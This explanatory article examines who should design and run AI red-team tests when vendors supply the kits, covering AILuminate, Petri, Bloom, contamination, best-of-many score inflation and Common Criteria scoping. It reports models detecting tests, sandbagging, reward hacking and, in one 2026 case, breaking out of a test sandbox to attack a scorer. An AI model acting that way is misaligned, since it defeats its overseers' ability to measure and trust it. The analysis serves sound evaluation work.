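# Who should design and run AI red-team tests when the vendor supplies the test

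## What a red-team suite is and how a product can be fitted to it

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system on purpose to find out how it can fail. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Typical targets are a chatbot that might explain how to make a weapon, or a software agent that might obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The name comes from the US military, which by the 1960s had a "red team" to model the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a "blue team" to represent the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*).

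Much red teaming is improvised work by people. Microsoft's in-house team has attacked more than 100 of the company's AI products, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the aim as emulating real attacks on whole systems, which goes further than benchmarks of the model alone. A red-team suite is a repeatable version of this work, made up of a fixed set of attack prompts or tasks, the software that runs them, a scoring rule and a pass mark. Anyone who has the suite can run it on the next version of a product, or on a competitor's, and compare the scores. But a company can fit its product to a fixed test, and the company that builds and sells the product (the vendor) often writes the suite, supplies the software or picks the tester. Who should do those jobs depends on how a suite works and how a product can pass one without being safe.

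### The parts of a suite

AILuminate, a chatbot safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, has all the usual parts of a red-team suite. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe them in detail in *AILuminate*.

- The threat model states who attacks, by what means, and what counts as harm. AILuminate covers 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and privacy, and two kinds of user: one who asks outright, and one who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. It leaves out the expert who revises each attack in the light of the last reply, and any conversation longer than one exchange.
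- Attack items are the prompts or tasks themselves. MLCommons bought 24,000 prompts, mainly from three contractors, and drew two sets of 12,000 at random. Developers can practise on one set. The other consists of held-out items, which vendors have not seen and cannot train on, and MLCommons grades on that set alone.
- The harness is the set of prompts, tools and control software through which the model runs. For a chatbot it does little more than send a prompt and store the reply. For an agent that works through many steps, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) counts memory and retries as part of the harness too, and warns that a poor one can stop a model from finishing a task it could otherwise complete.
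- A scorer decides whether each reply is a failure. AILuminate combines the verdicts of several language models. MLCommons keeps the models and the combining rule secret, because a vendor that had them could use them as a filter and get a perfect score from an imperfect product.
- The pass mark turns a failure rate into a verdict. AILuminate's top grade, Excellent, allows violations in at most 0.1% of replies. The four lower grades compare the product with a reference built from two small open models, so the standard rises as those models improve.
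- Last comes the report. Feffer and colleagues looked at six red-team exercises and found that developers had released examples of the harmful behaviour in only three. One of the three came with a full set of 38,961 attacks. No standard for disclosure existed.

### Who does which job

A single company can set the scope of a red-team test, write and run the attacks, choose and pay the tester, judge the result and publish it. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

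Other arrangements move some of the jobs. A vendor-supplied kit is a suite that the vendor hands to customers to run. In a customer-run test, the organisation that buys or deploys the product writes attacks around its own uses. An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI systems and that the vendor neither owns nor controls. A government tester is a public body that does the same work for the state. A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to outsiders who find failures within published rules. The usual division of labour looks like this:

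| Arrangement | Sets the scope | Writes the attacks | Runs them | Chooses and pays the tester | Judges the result | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-supplied kit | Vendor | Vendor | Customer or vendor | Customer or vendor | Vendor's scorer | Whoever ran the kit |
| Customer-run test | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer, if anyone |
| Independent evaluator | Evaluator, within the access the vendor grants | Evaluator | Evaluator | Usually the vendor | Evaluator | Evaluator, often after vendor review |
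| Government tester | Government | Government | Government | Government | Government | Government or vendor |
| Bug bounty | Vendor | Outside researchers | Outside researchers | Vendor, per finding | Vendor | Depends on the vendor's rules |

In practice, a vendor may supply only part of a test. Microsoft's red team gives away PyRIT, an open-source framework for red teaming. A customer who writes its own attacks and runs them through PyRIT against a Microsoft product relies on the vendor only for the harness. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, chooses which risks to test for and writes and runs its own tests, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, but it needs a company's cooperation to test a model before release. When UK AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its staff devised the attack, and OpenAI supplied the malicious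 requests that the attack had to get the model to answer.

"Independent" testing can also refer to several divisions of labour. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes some outside assessors who re-run or review the developer's own tests, others who apply their own methods, and others who lend expertise to the internal team. An assessor who re-runs the vendor's tests can catch mistakes in arithmetic or set-up, but the vendor still wrote the tests. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside teams bring their own methods and payment does not depend on the results, but OpenAI invites the testers and reviews and approves what they publish.

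Some outside organizations publish comparisons of several vendors. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four leading models under identical conditions and ranked them by what an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards. MLCommons also tested products from leading vendors against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives the results without names, so a buyer cannot use them to choose a product.

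### Four routes to an undeserved pass

The most familiar way to fit a product to a red-team suite is to train it on the test prompts. A vendor may do this deliberately, or the prompts may enter its training data through an ordinary web crawl (contamination). Either way, the model learns to refuse those prompts and their close variants. A vendor can also train the product to refuse anything that falls under the test's hazard categories. AILuminate's rules forbid this, and MLCommons can permanently ban a vendor that does it.

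A vendor can also narrow the test's scope to leave out the weak part of the product or the strong kind of attacker. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, leaves much of that choice to the vendor. The result is then accurate but doesn't measure the risks that matter. Shipping a different version from the one tested has the same effect, so AILuminate's rules require an advertised product to have the same weights, standing instructions and safety filters as the tested one.

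A product can also be fitted to a suite by detecting the test and behaving well only while it lasts. Some diesel cars did this in emissions laboratories, and a language model might do it if it picks up cues that it is being evaluated.

The last route is to leave the product unchanged and find a lenient tester. An honest tester can be lenient by doing too little elicitation, the effort to draw out the strongest capability or worst behaviour a system can produce. In one set of UK AISI hacking exercises cited in OpenAI's playbook, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported a less dangerous model without meaning to mislead anyone.

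### The overfitting gap

Training on the items leaves a trace that a customer or evaluator can measure. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. Take that rate on fresh attacks, subtract the rate on the known suite, and the result is the overfitting gap:

G = p_fresh − p_known

Suppose a vendor's kit holds 1,000 attacks and ten of them succeed, so p_known is 1%. A customer writes 200 fresh attacks on the same hazards and 24 succeed, so p_fresh is 12% and the gap G is 11 percentage points. The standard error of the fresh rate is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or about 2.3 points. The kit's rate adds very little uncertainty because the kit is large and its rate is low. A 95% interval for G runs from roughly 6.5 to 15.5 points, which is too far above zero for chance in the draw of attacks to explain the gap.

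The gap might arise because the customer's attacks are harder than the vendor's, in which case they will also succeed more often against a product that was never tuned to the kit. Running both sets on a comparison model that has never been exposed to the kit, such as one finished before the kit existed, can test this. If the attack success rate on the comparison model rises from 2% with the kit to 13% with the fresh attacks, difficulty accounts for the whole 11-point gap. If it rises from 2% to only 5%, difficulty accounts for about 3 points, and the other 8 suggest exposure to the kit, with a standard error of about 2.8 points.

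The subtraction works only if the two models start from similar attack success rates. If the fresh attacks were twice as effective against every model, a weak comparison model's rate would rise from 15% to 30%. That 15-point increase would seem to explain the product's 11-point increase, but doubling would have raised the product's rate only from 1% to 2%.

A tester can bias the fresh rate too, by refining the 200 attacks against the product for a week and then reporting the final score. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, tells evaluators to tune on one set of items and report on another they have not looked at. The guidance is for automated capability tests and excludes red teaming, but the same reasoning applies to it.

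Gaps much larger than 11 points occur in practice. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested guardrail models, which screen prompts before they reach the main model. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. If we used Granite-Guardian as the comparison model, we would attribute nearly all of Qwen3Guard's drop to prior exposure to the public prompts.

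The comparison is poor, however, because a classifier that is right about half the time on a two-way choice has little room to fall. Two other models that started above 80% lost 38 and 46 points, so unless all three had trained on the public collections, a good part of the drop probably came from the new prompts. Young wrote these in the language of business and research, without open menace, and nearly all of them were harmful, while the public set included hundreds of harmless ones. Young accepts that the gap does not prove contamination.

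*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports results on a new set of problems built to measure overfitting to GSM8k, a well-known arithmetic test. Some models lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new problems, while the frontier models at the time lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's own items tended to lose more, which a difference in difficulty alone would not explain.

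A small G is weaker evidence than a large one, because it can occur alongside the other three routes. Fresh attacks inside a narrowed scope don't test what the vendor left out. Fresh attacks sent through the vendor's harness may carry the same cues that reveal it is a test. A lenient tester's new attacks may be as weak as the old ones.

### What zero failures can show

Vendors often report that no attack succeeded. If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the rule of three puts the product's failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule follows from the chance that a product that gives way to a share p of attacks withstands all n, which is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no successful attacks in 200 attempts, a vendor can therefore claim a failure rate below about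 1.5%, and with none in 1,000, below about 0.3%.

AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts for each hazard. Even if a product had no violations on one hazard, that would be too few prompts to establish, at 95% confidence, the 0.1% violation rate that the Excellent grade stands for. That would take about 3,000 prompts with no violations. A result with no violations on all 12,000 prompts would support an upper bound of 0.025% across all hazards together.

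The bound also assumes that the items are independent. If 1,000 items are 50 ideas in 20 wordings each, and the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, then n is 50 and the bound is 6%. If the scorer also misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 12%.

The bound does not hold when the vendor knows the attacks, because the derivation treats the n attacks as a random draw from those the product will meet. A vendor that has patched its product against each of the kit's 1,000 attacks will see zero failures whatever p is. If the product still fails against 12% of other attacks, the 0.3% bound is too low by a factor of 40, and running the kit again will not reveal the error.

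The bound applies to a single attempt, but an adaptive attacker can make many. At a failure rate of 0.3%, 1,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Attackers also learn from each refusal. In an early study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval optimised its attack prompts against the target, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Ghosh and colleagues say that an expert who adapted to a specific model would get a much higher failure rate than their benchmark reports. According to The Decoder, UK AISI took six hours to develop an attack on GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged.

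## Test kits supplied by the vendor

OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5, and vendors now also give testers guidance and tools. OpenAI gives outside evaluators guidance on elicitation and asks them to run its coding agent, Codex, as part of the harness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has released two auditing tools, Petri and Bloom, that anyone can run against any model. Microsoft's *PyRIT* combines a command-line scanner for repeatable checks, a graphical interface for exploring by hand and a Python framework for building new attacks. It connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

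A tester who uses PyRIT still has to decide what to test and how. When Microsoft announced the toolkit in 2024, it wrote that automation was necessary for scale but did not replace manual probing. Petri leaves fewer of these decisions to the tester because it comes with its own scenarios, attacker and scorer.

### A Petri audit from scenario to score

An audit starts with a seed, a short plain-English description of a situation to test. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, has more than 170 seeds. One tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode.

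A language model called the auditor reads the seed. It invents the user, writes the standing instructions for the model under test (the target) and then talks to the target for up to 30 turns. If the scenario involves tools, such as an email account, the auditor also makes up the tools' replies. When the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

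Another model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 dimensions, including flattery and whether the target detected that it was being tested. It justifies each score in writing, citing particular messages. Running all the default seeds typically takes a few hours, and a person can then read the transcripts with the worst scores.

Petri has no pass mark. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran 181 seeds on each target with two auditors, one of its own models and one of OpenAI's. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored each of the 362 transcripts, which gave 1,086 scores per target. Anthropic considers these scores meaningful mainly in relation to one another. Their absolute level depends on how many seeds could plausibly bring out a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. Whoever picks the seeds can therefore change the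 score substantially without changing the model.

When Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025, it tested 14 models on 111 seeds and found that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic had built both the test and the top-ranked model, but that doesn't make the result wrong. In the later round with judges from three companies, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well. Anthropic also warned that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison.

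In version 2.0 of Petri, Anthropic tried to make the tests harder to recognise. It rewrote seed instructions and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, the two changes cut signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. They also made the temptations in some scenarios less conspicuous. Several models then scored lower for taking drastic action unprompted, and after reading the transcripts Anthropic thought that some had missed the temptation. *Petri Dish*, an add-on from Meridian Labs, makes the tests more like real use by running the target inside a product harness, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with that product's own instructions and tools.

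Petri looks for unexpected behaviour, while Bloom measures how often a known behaviour occurs. Bloom interprets a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might elicit it, plays them out with the target model and judges the transcripts (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). To check the judging, the team labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the scores of 11 judge models with the human scores. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a correlation of 0.86. The team thinks Claude models did best partly because it had refined the judging prompts using those models' mistakes.

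The results also depend on which model plays out the scenarios. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues gave a model a deliberate quirk, a growing peppiness, and had several other models try to bring it out. With GPT-5 as the tester, the quirky model scored about one point above the normal version. With the other testers, the difference was about six points. A customer who saw only the GPT-5 result would have concluded there was little to find.

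### The case for vendor kits

OpenAI argues in its May 2026 playbook that without the vendor's help, an outside evaluator may test a weaker system than the one customers and attackers will use. On the company's own cyber ranges (simulated networks for hacking exercises), GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant information as a run gets longer. An evaluator who left compaction out would have understated what the model could do. The vendor is likely to know about such a need first, because it has seen the model work in its own products. OpenAI also points to CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents, where switching the harness to Anthropic's Claude Code changed both the scores and the cost of getting them.

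The token budget matters for the same reason. OpenAI says a report should call the score a lower bound when results are still improving at the largest budget tested, as UK AISI's were at 100 million tokens. It also recommends reporting the expected cost per success where evaluators can measure it.

The playbook matches the harness to the claim that the evaluator wants to make:

| Claim | Harness | What the report should give |
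|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | The strongest credible set-up that a capable user would have | Tools, guidance, budget and cost |
| One model outperforms another | One shared harness, or a set of standard ones chosen in advance | The common tasks, scoring and budget |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question | The safeguards tested and the attacker's effort |

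OpenAI asks evaluators who test the capabilities of its models to run at least a common baseline through Codex, the interface that customers are likely to use. Evaluators can also add stronger harnesses. This is reasonable, because a customer can learn little about a product with memory, tools and retries from a low score on a stripped-down interface.

OpenAI also suggests Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents from different vendors. The company's interest is more obvious here because it develops Codex for its own models, so a rival's model may do worse in it than in the harness its own developer built. The code is open, so others can look for this bias, and using several standard harnesses, which the playbook offers as an alternative, would reduce it. OpenAI concedes that the ideal, a separate harness for every task and system, is impractical at present.

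A shared set-up makes results easier to compare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete at a given reliability. It uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for every model in a batch. When METR enlarged its task set and moved to new software, it announced the change and retested models. When customers each write their own attacks and choose their own settings, the results fit their uses but are hard to compare.

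Testers need to read what the model did, whichever harness they use. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut in the task or the scorer. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The vendor can also supply evidence that outsiders can't get any other way. Apollo, another evaluation organisation, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead to retraining or block its release. The model answered correctly, but OpenAI had also given Apollo access to the model's reasoning. In 52% of the samples in this test, and in none of the comparison samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. With the answers alone, Apollo would have had less reason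 to doubt the result.

An evaluator can accept most of a vendor's help with elicitation without much suspicion, because advice that makes a model look more dangerous works against a vendor that wants a clean safety report. The problem is advice the vendor leaves out, since the results don't show that a tool or a better prompt was missing. Evaluators therefore have a reason to treat the vendor's kit as a minimum and have someone else look for better elicitation methods.

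Attack items supplied by the vendor are most useful for showing that safeguards fail. UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards worked across a list of malicious queries supplied by OpenAI, including in multi-step work by an agent. Since OpenAI chose the queries, it could hardly object that they were unfair or outside its policy. If the safeguards had held, the result would have been much weaker evidence, because OpenAI could have tuned them to the list.

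### Contamination and tuning

On a test of dangerous capabilities, contamination makes the model look more capable and therefore more dangerous than it is, but on a test of refusals it makes the product look safer than it is.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types by the remedy that each one gets past. Their examples come from capability benchmarks, but the types carry over to red teaming:

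| Type | What reaches the model | Red-team example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | The kit's prompts, or translations of them, are in the training data | Keep items private; filter the training data |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | The kit's author adapted prompts from a public collection that is in the training data | Track sources; write items that combine several |
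| Temporal | An outcome that became known after the author wrote the item | A hacking exercise uses a software flaw whose fix has since appeared online | Use matters still unresolved at the training cutoff |
| Distributional | The pattern that the items share | New prompts follow the template of the old ones | Vary the surface of the items and report the change in score |
| Acquired | The answer, during the run | An agent finds the solution on the web or in leftover files | Isolate the test; read the transcripts |

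Keeping test items private and held out prevents only direct training on them. Such training can also use reworded items, which a filter that searches the training data for exact matches will miss. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, reached GPT-4's level on a benchmark after training on reworded versions of its items.

The acquired type matters more as agents improve, and test designers cannot rule it out in advance because it depends on what a particular model does in a particular run. In July 2026, models being tested on a hacking benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and into another organisation's systems. The company running the test first said that the break-in had reached an answer key. Independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scorer. The company and the investigators agree that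 the models also obtained the answers by another route in the same runs. The company had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, so the case does not show how often this would happen in ordinary testing.

Published results rarely give enough detail to determine which routes were open. Angulo and colleagues had two coders review 41 documents (20 evaluation papers and 21 releases from seven organisations). Only 13% reported the elicitation budget, and none addressed all five types of contamination. These figures are rough because the coders' median agreement was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly over when a question applied to a document.

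A vendor can also tune a product to a known test without training on any of its items. Anthropic studied this with its agentic-misalignment evaluation, which tests whether a model working in a fictional company resorts to acts such as blackmail. Researchers trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in the test. The measured rate of misalignment fell, but the model did no better on held-out automated audits. Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

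Other training did carry over to situations unlike the test. It used stories about AIs that behave admirably and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 has scored zero on the agentic-misalignment evaluation. A customer can't tell from that score which kind of training produced it. Anthropic can judge this better because it knows what it trained on and has other audits to compare. Anthropic has since run newly written scenarios through Petri and still found harmful or misaligned behaviour in the models tested.

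Testing with new prompts instead of known ones can reverse a buyer's ranking of two models. All ten guardrail models in Young's study did worse on the new prompts, and Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, fell behind Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

Test software can prevent memorisation by writing new items for every run. Anthropic gave the contamination of training sets as one of its reasons for building Bloom, which produces different scenarios each time, even from the same starting file. But anyone can download Bloom, and a vendor could use it to train its model on thousands of similar scenarios. Customers would therefore still need some tests from a source that the vendor does not have.

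### The best of many attempts

A vendor that has never seen the items can still get a flattering score by taking the test many times and publishing the best result. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena is not a safety test, but picking the best of many results inflates safety scores in the same way.

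Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 over the three months in which the researchers tracked private testing, and academic laboratories had none. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to Arena about how rarely its model appeared.

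To test how much a second attempt could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. It also said that any provider could submit as many private versions as it liked, within Arena's capacity. The point about noise is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because noise is what a company exploits when it publishes its best score. If θ is a model's true score and each of N attempts returns θ plus an independent error with standard deviation σ, then the expected best score is

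E[max] = θ + c_N σ

where c_N grows with the number of attempts. For normally distributed errors it is 0 for one attempt, about 0.56 for two and about 2.0 for 27. The intervals for Cohere's identical copies were roughly 21 points either side, which implies a σ of about 11. A company that entered 27 identical copies could therefore expect its best one to score about 22 points too high. Real versions differ in quality as well, so choosing among them partly rewards real improvement, at least in what Arena measures.

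The same arithmetic applies to a red-team kit. Suppose a vendor has 20 candidate versions of a product, 5% of attacks succeed against each, and the vendor runs a 200-item kit once on each version. If the versions fail on different items, the best of them will show an attack success rate of a little over 2%. If the vendor reports that result without the other 19, the report will mislead readers even if every number in it is accurate.

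Repeated testing also gives the vendor more of the test to train on. A developer that serves its model through its own interface sees every prompt Arena sends it. When Singh and colleagues raised their own entries from one version to three, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained models on a fixed amount of data, varying the proportion that came from Arena. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track the leaderboard. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% but improved little on other tasks. An evaluator who sends secret attacks through a vendor's interface also gives the vendor material to train on, unless the vendor agrees not to keep them.

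Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, with no retractions, and limit each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena's policy of April 2026 lets an unreleased model appear on the leaderboard with a preliminary score if the provider publicly commits to making it available within two weeks. The provider must also keep the model open to Arena for at least 30 days. These conditions make it harder to advertise a model that the public never gets, but readers still can't learn from them how many other private versions the model beat.

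### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A test kit has a fixed list of attacks, even if no vendor has trained on it and each vendor runs it only once. Real attackers can study a defence and change their approach. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed sets of attacks or weak automated ones. Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people broke the defences in every scenario they faced, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

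The defenders could have got their original results without cheating. Attack collections contain prompts that worked on some earlier model when the collection was published, and a new defence can block all of them and still fail against slightly different ones. The gap between near zero and 90% combines the effect of any fitting to known attacks with the greater strength of the new ones. The study wasn't designed to separate the two, so the gap doesn't measure overfitting in the sense of G.

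Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and tested only whether a defence could be broken, so a defence that failed may still deter people with little time or money. Their results also cannot be compared across defences, because they followed each original paper's test procedure. Still, the study gives strong reason not to treat a perfect score on a fixed kit as evidence that a defence would withstand a determined attacker.

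Fixed kits are still useful because a vendor that runs the same list on every new version will notice if an old weakness has returned. A failure on an old attack counts no matter who wrote the attack. Petri's auditor changes course in response to the target, so it is less exposed to the problem with fixed kits. Its results are limited by the quality of the auditor model, and Anthropic said at the launch that relying on current AI systems as auditors puts a fundamental limit on the tests.

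### Who owns the testing tools

Customers who want a kit from someone other than the model's vendor can buy one from a tool vendor, a company that makes testing software but not the model under test. A tool vendor can quickly lose this independence if a model developer buys it. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications and reports the weaknesses it finds. The purchase was still subject to the usual closing conditions. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's automated red teaming into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, along with reports that customers can use to show regulators and auditors what they have tested.

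Promptfoo was small but widely used. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that it had 23 staff, that more than 350,000 developers had used its software, and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* cites a reported valuation of $86 million from the previous year. That is a modest sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and many of its customers use the tool to check OpenAI's models.

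Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the software open source and to go on supporting models from many providers. Open code protects customers, because they can see if a new version drops an attack or loosens the scoring, and can keep using the old one. But it also lets every vendor read the attacks and train against them. OpenAI will have further influence that customers can't see in the code, such as which new attacks the staff work on first and whether the model team hears about them before customers do. There is no evidence that OpenAI has weakened the tests. Once the sale is complete, though, a customer who runs Promptfoo against an OpenAI model is using a vendor-supplied kit, even if the software looks the same.

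Companies that sell security and monitoring products may be buying testing firms too. LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework* reports that Cisco announced plans in April 2026 to acquire Galileo, another evaluation company, and fold it into its Splunk monitoring software. LayerLens sells a competing product and has a reason to make such deals sound alarming. It writes in the summary that platform companies own four of the six main evaluation firms, but it names only two, and in the main text it counts four as still independent. Cisco's interest would also differ from OpenAI's, at least where Cisco did not build the model the customer is testing.

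Anthropic, by contrast, has given up control over future versions of Petri. It has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic then handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral. The transfer doesn't settle who supplies the models that do the testing. The example commands in Meridian's documentation use Claude as both auditor and judge, with an OpenAI model as the target. A tester can change all three with a few words, and Gupta and colleagues' results depended so much on that choice that it would be sensible to run an audit with auditors and judges from more than one company.

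Vendors are also helping to write the criteria that future testers will apply. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's part in founding the Appia Foundation, a body hosted by the Linux Foundation that will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems. OpenAI presents its playbook as groundwork for such standards. Much of the playbook is about disclosing the harness, budget and checks behind a score, details an outside evaluator would want no matter who proposed the rule. But a standards body would have more reason to let someone with no product in the comparison decide whether a particular vendor's harness should be the minimum for a test.

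## How Common Criteria lets the vendor set the scope

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of IT products, including operating systems, firewalls and smartcards. The United States, Canada and several European countries agreed on it in the 1990s so that vendors would no longer need a separate evaluation in each country. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA) had tested products itself in the US. Under Common Criteria, a commercial laboratory does the testing and a certification body reviews its report. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory and writes the document that sets the scope of the testing.

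### From protection profile to certificate

A company that wants a certificate for a new smartcard goes through these steps:

1. It looks for a protection profile, a set of security requirements for a whole class of products. A smartcard profile lists the threats to smartcards, the protections they need and some assumptions about how people will use them.
2. It writes a security target, which applies those requirements to its own card. In the original scheme, a company that found no suitable profile could write its own requirements.
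3. The security target also marks out the target of evaluation, the thing under test. This can be the whole product or only part of it.
4. The company picks an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1, which calls for functional testing, to EAL7, which also calls for a formally verified design. A higher level means a more thorough examination, but the card need not have any more security features.
5. An accredited laboratory examines the card and its documents against the security target, and writes a report.
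6. A certification body reviews the report and issues the certificate. In Britain this was an arm of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In the US it is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA runs.
7. Other countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept the certificate, although any of them can refuse on grounds of national security.

*How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes protection profiles as reusable templates that users typically define in advance. Anderson (2008), in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, writes that in practice anyone can propose one and take it to a laboratory of their choice. Quality therefore varies. A 1999 profile for cash machines contained no security policy and missed many problems that experts had already documented.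 A later German profile for doctors' and nurses' identity cards went through the possible attacks in detail. Both specified assurance level EAL4 with some additions, so a buyer who compared only the levels would have thought them equally demanding.

### What the Windows certificates covered

Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002. The security target followed a profile that the NSA had written for ordinary commercial systems. Its assumptions were that users were cooperative, that there were no determined attackers, and that any other computer Windows communicated with was under the same management and security policy. An office PC that opens web pages and email from strangers does not meet the last assumption, so even an accurate certificate could give the office almost no information about the attacks it would face.

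Microsoft's assumptions were in public documents, but a buyer had to read them to learn that the certificate did not cover the usual way of using the product. Anderson writes that evaluations of Windows and Linux typically covered a workstation with no network connection or removable media. In such a set-up, the laboratory confirms little more than that the system has a logon process and working file permissions. Narrow configurations are older than Common Criteria. When the US government ran its own evaluations, it approved Windows NT only for workstations without disks.

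The certificate also applied to only one fixed version, so customers could keep the certified product only by forgoing Microsoft's monthly patches and leaving known security holes open. Anderson blames a similar approval process for leaving hospitals with obsolete PCs, which attackers used in the first large distributed denial-of-service attack.

A vendor can also set the scope to exclude the hardest problem. Smartcard makers wanted European law to recognise signatures made with their cards, and supporters wrote several profiles for a "secure signature-creation device". The profiles covered the card but left out the PC that shows people what they are signing. Malicious software on the PC could display one document and send another to the card, and even a secure card would sign it.

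Mary Ann Davidson, then Oracle's chief security officer, saw this flexibility as one of the scheme's strengths. In a 2007 GCN interview, *In defense of common criteria*, she said that a vendor could make a new kind of security claim by choosing the target of evaluation, and could start at a low assurance level and work up. The flexibility helps a company with a new type of product, because the company can get a certificate before anyone has written a profile. It helps the buyer less, since two certified firewalls may have gone through different tests.

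### PIN terminals and smartcard chips

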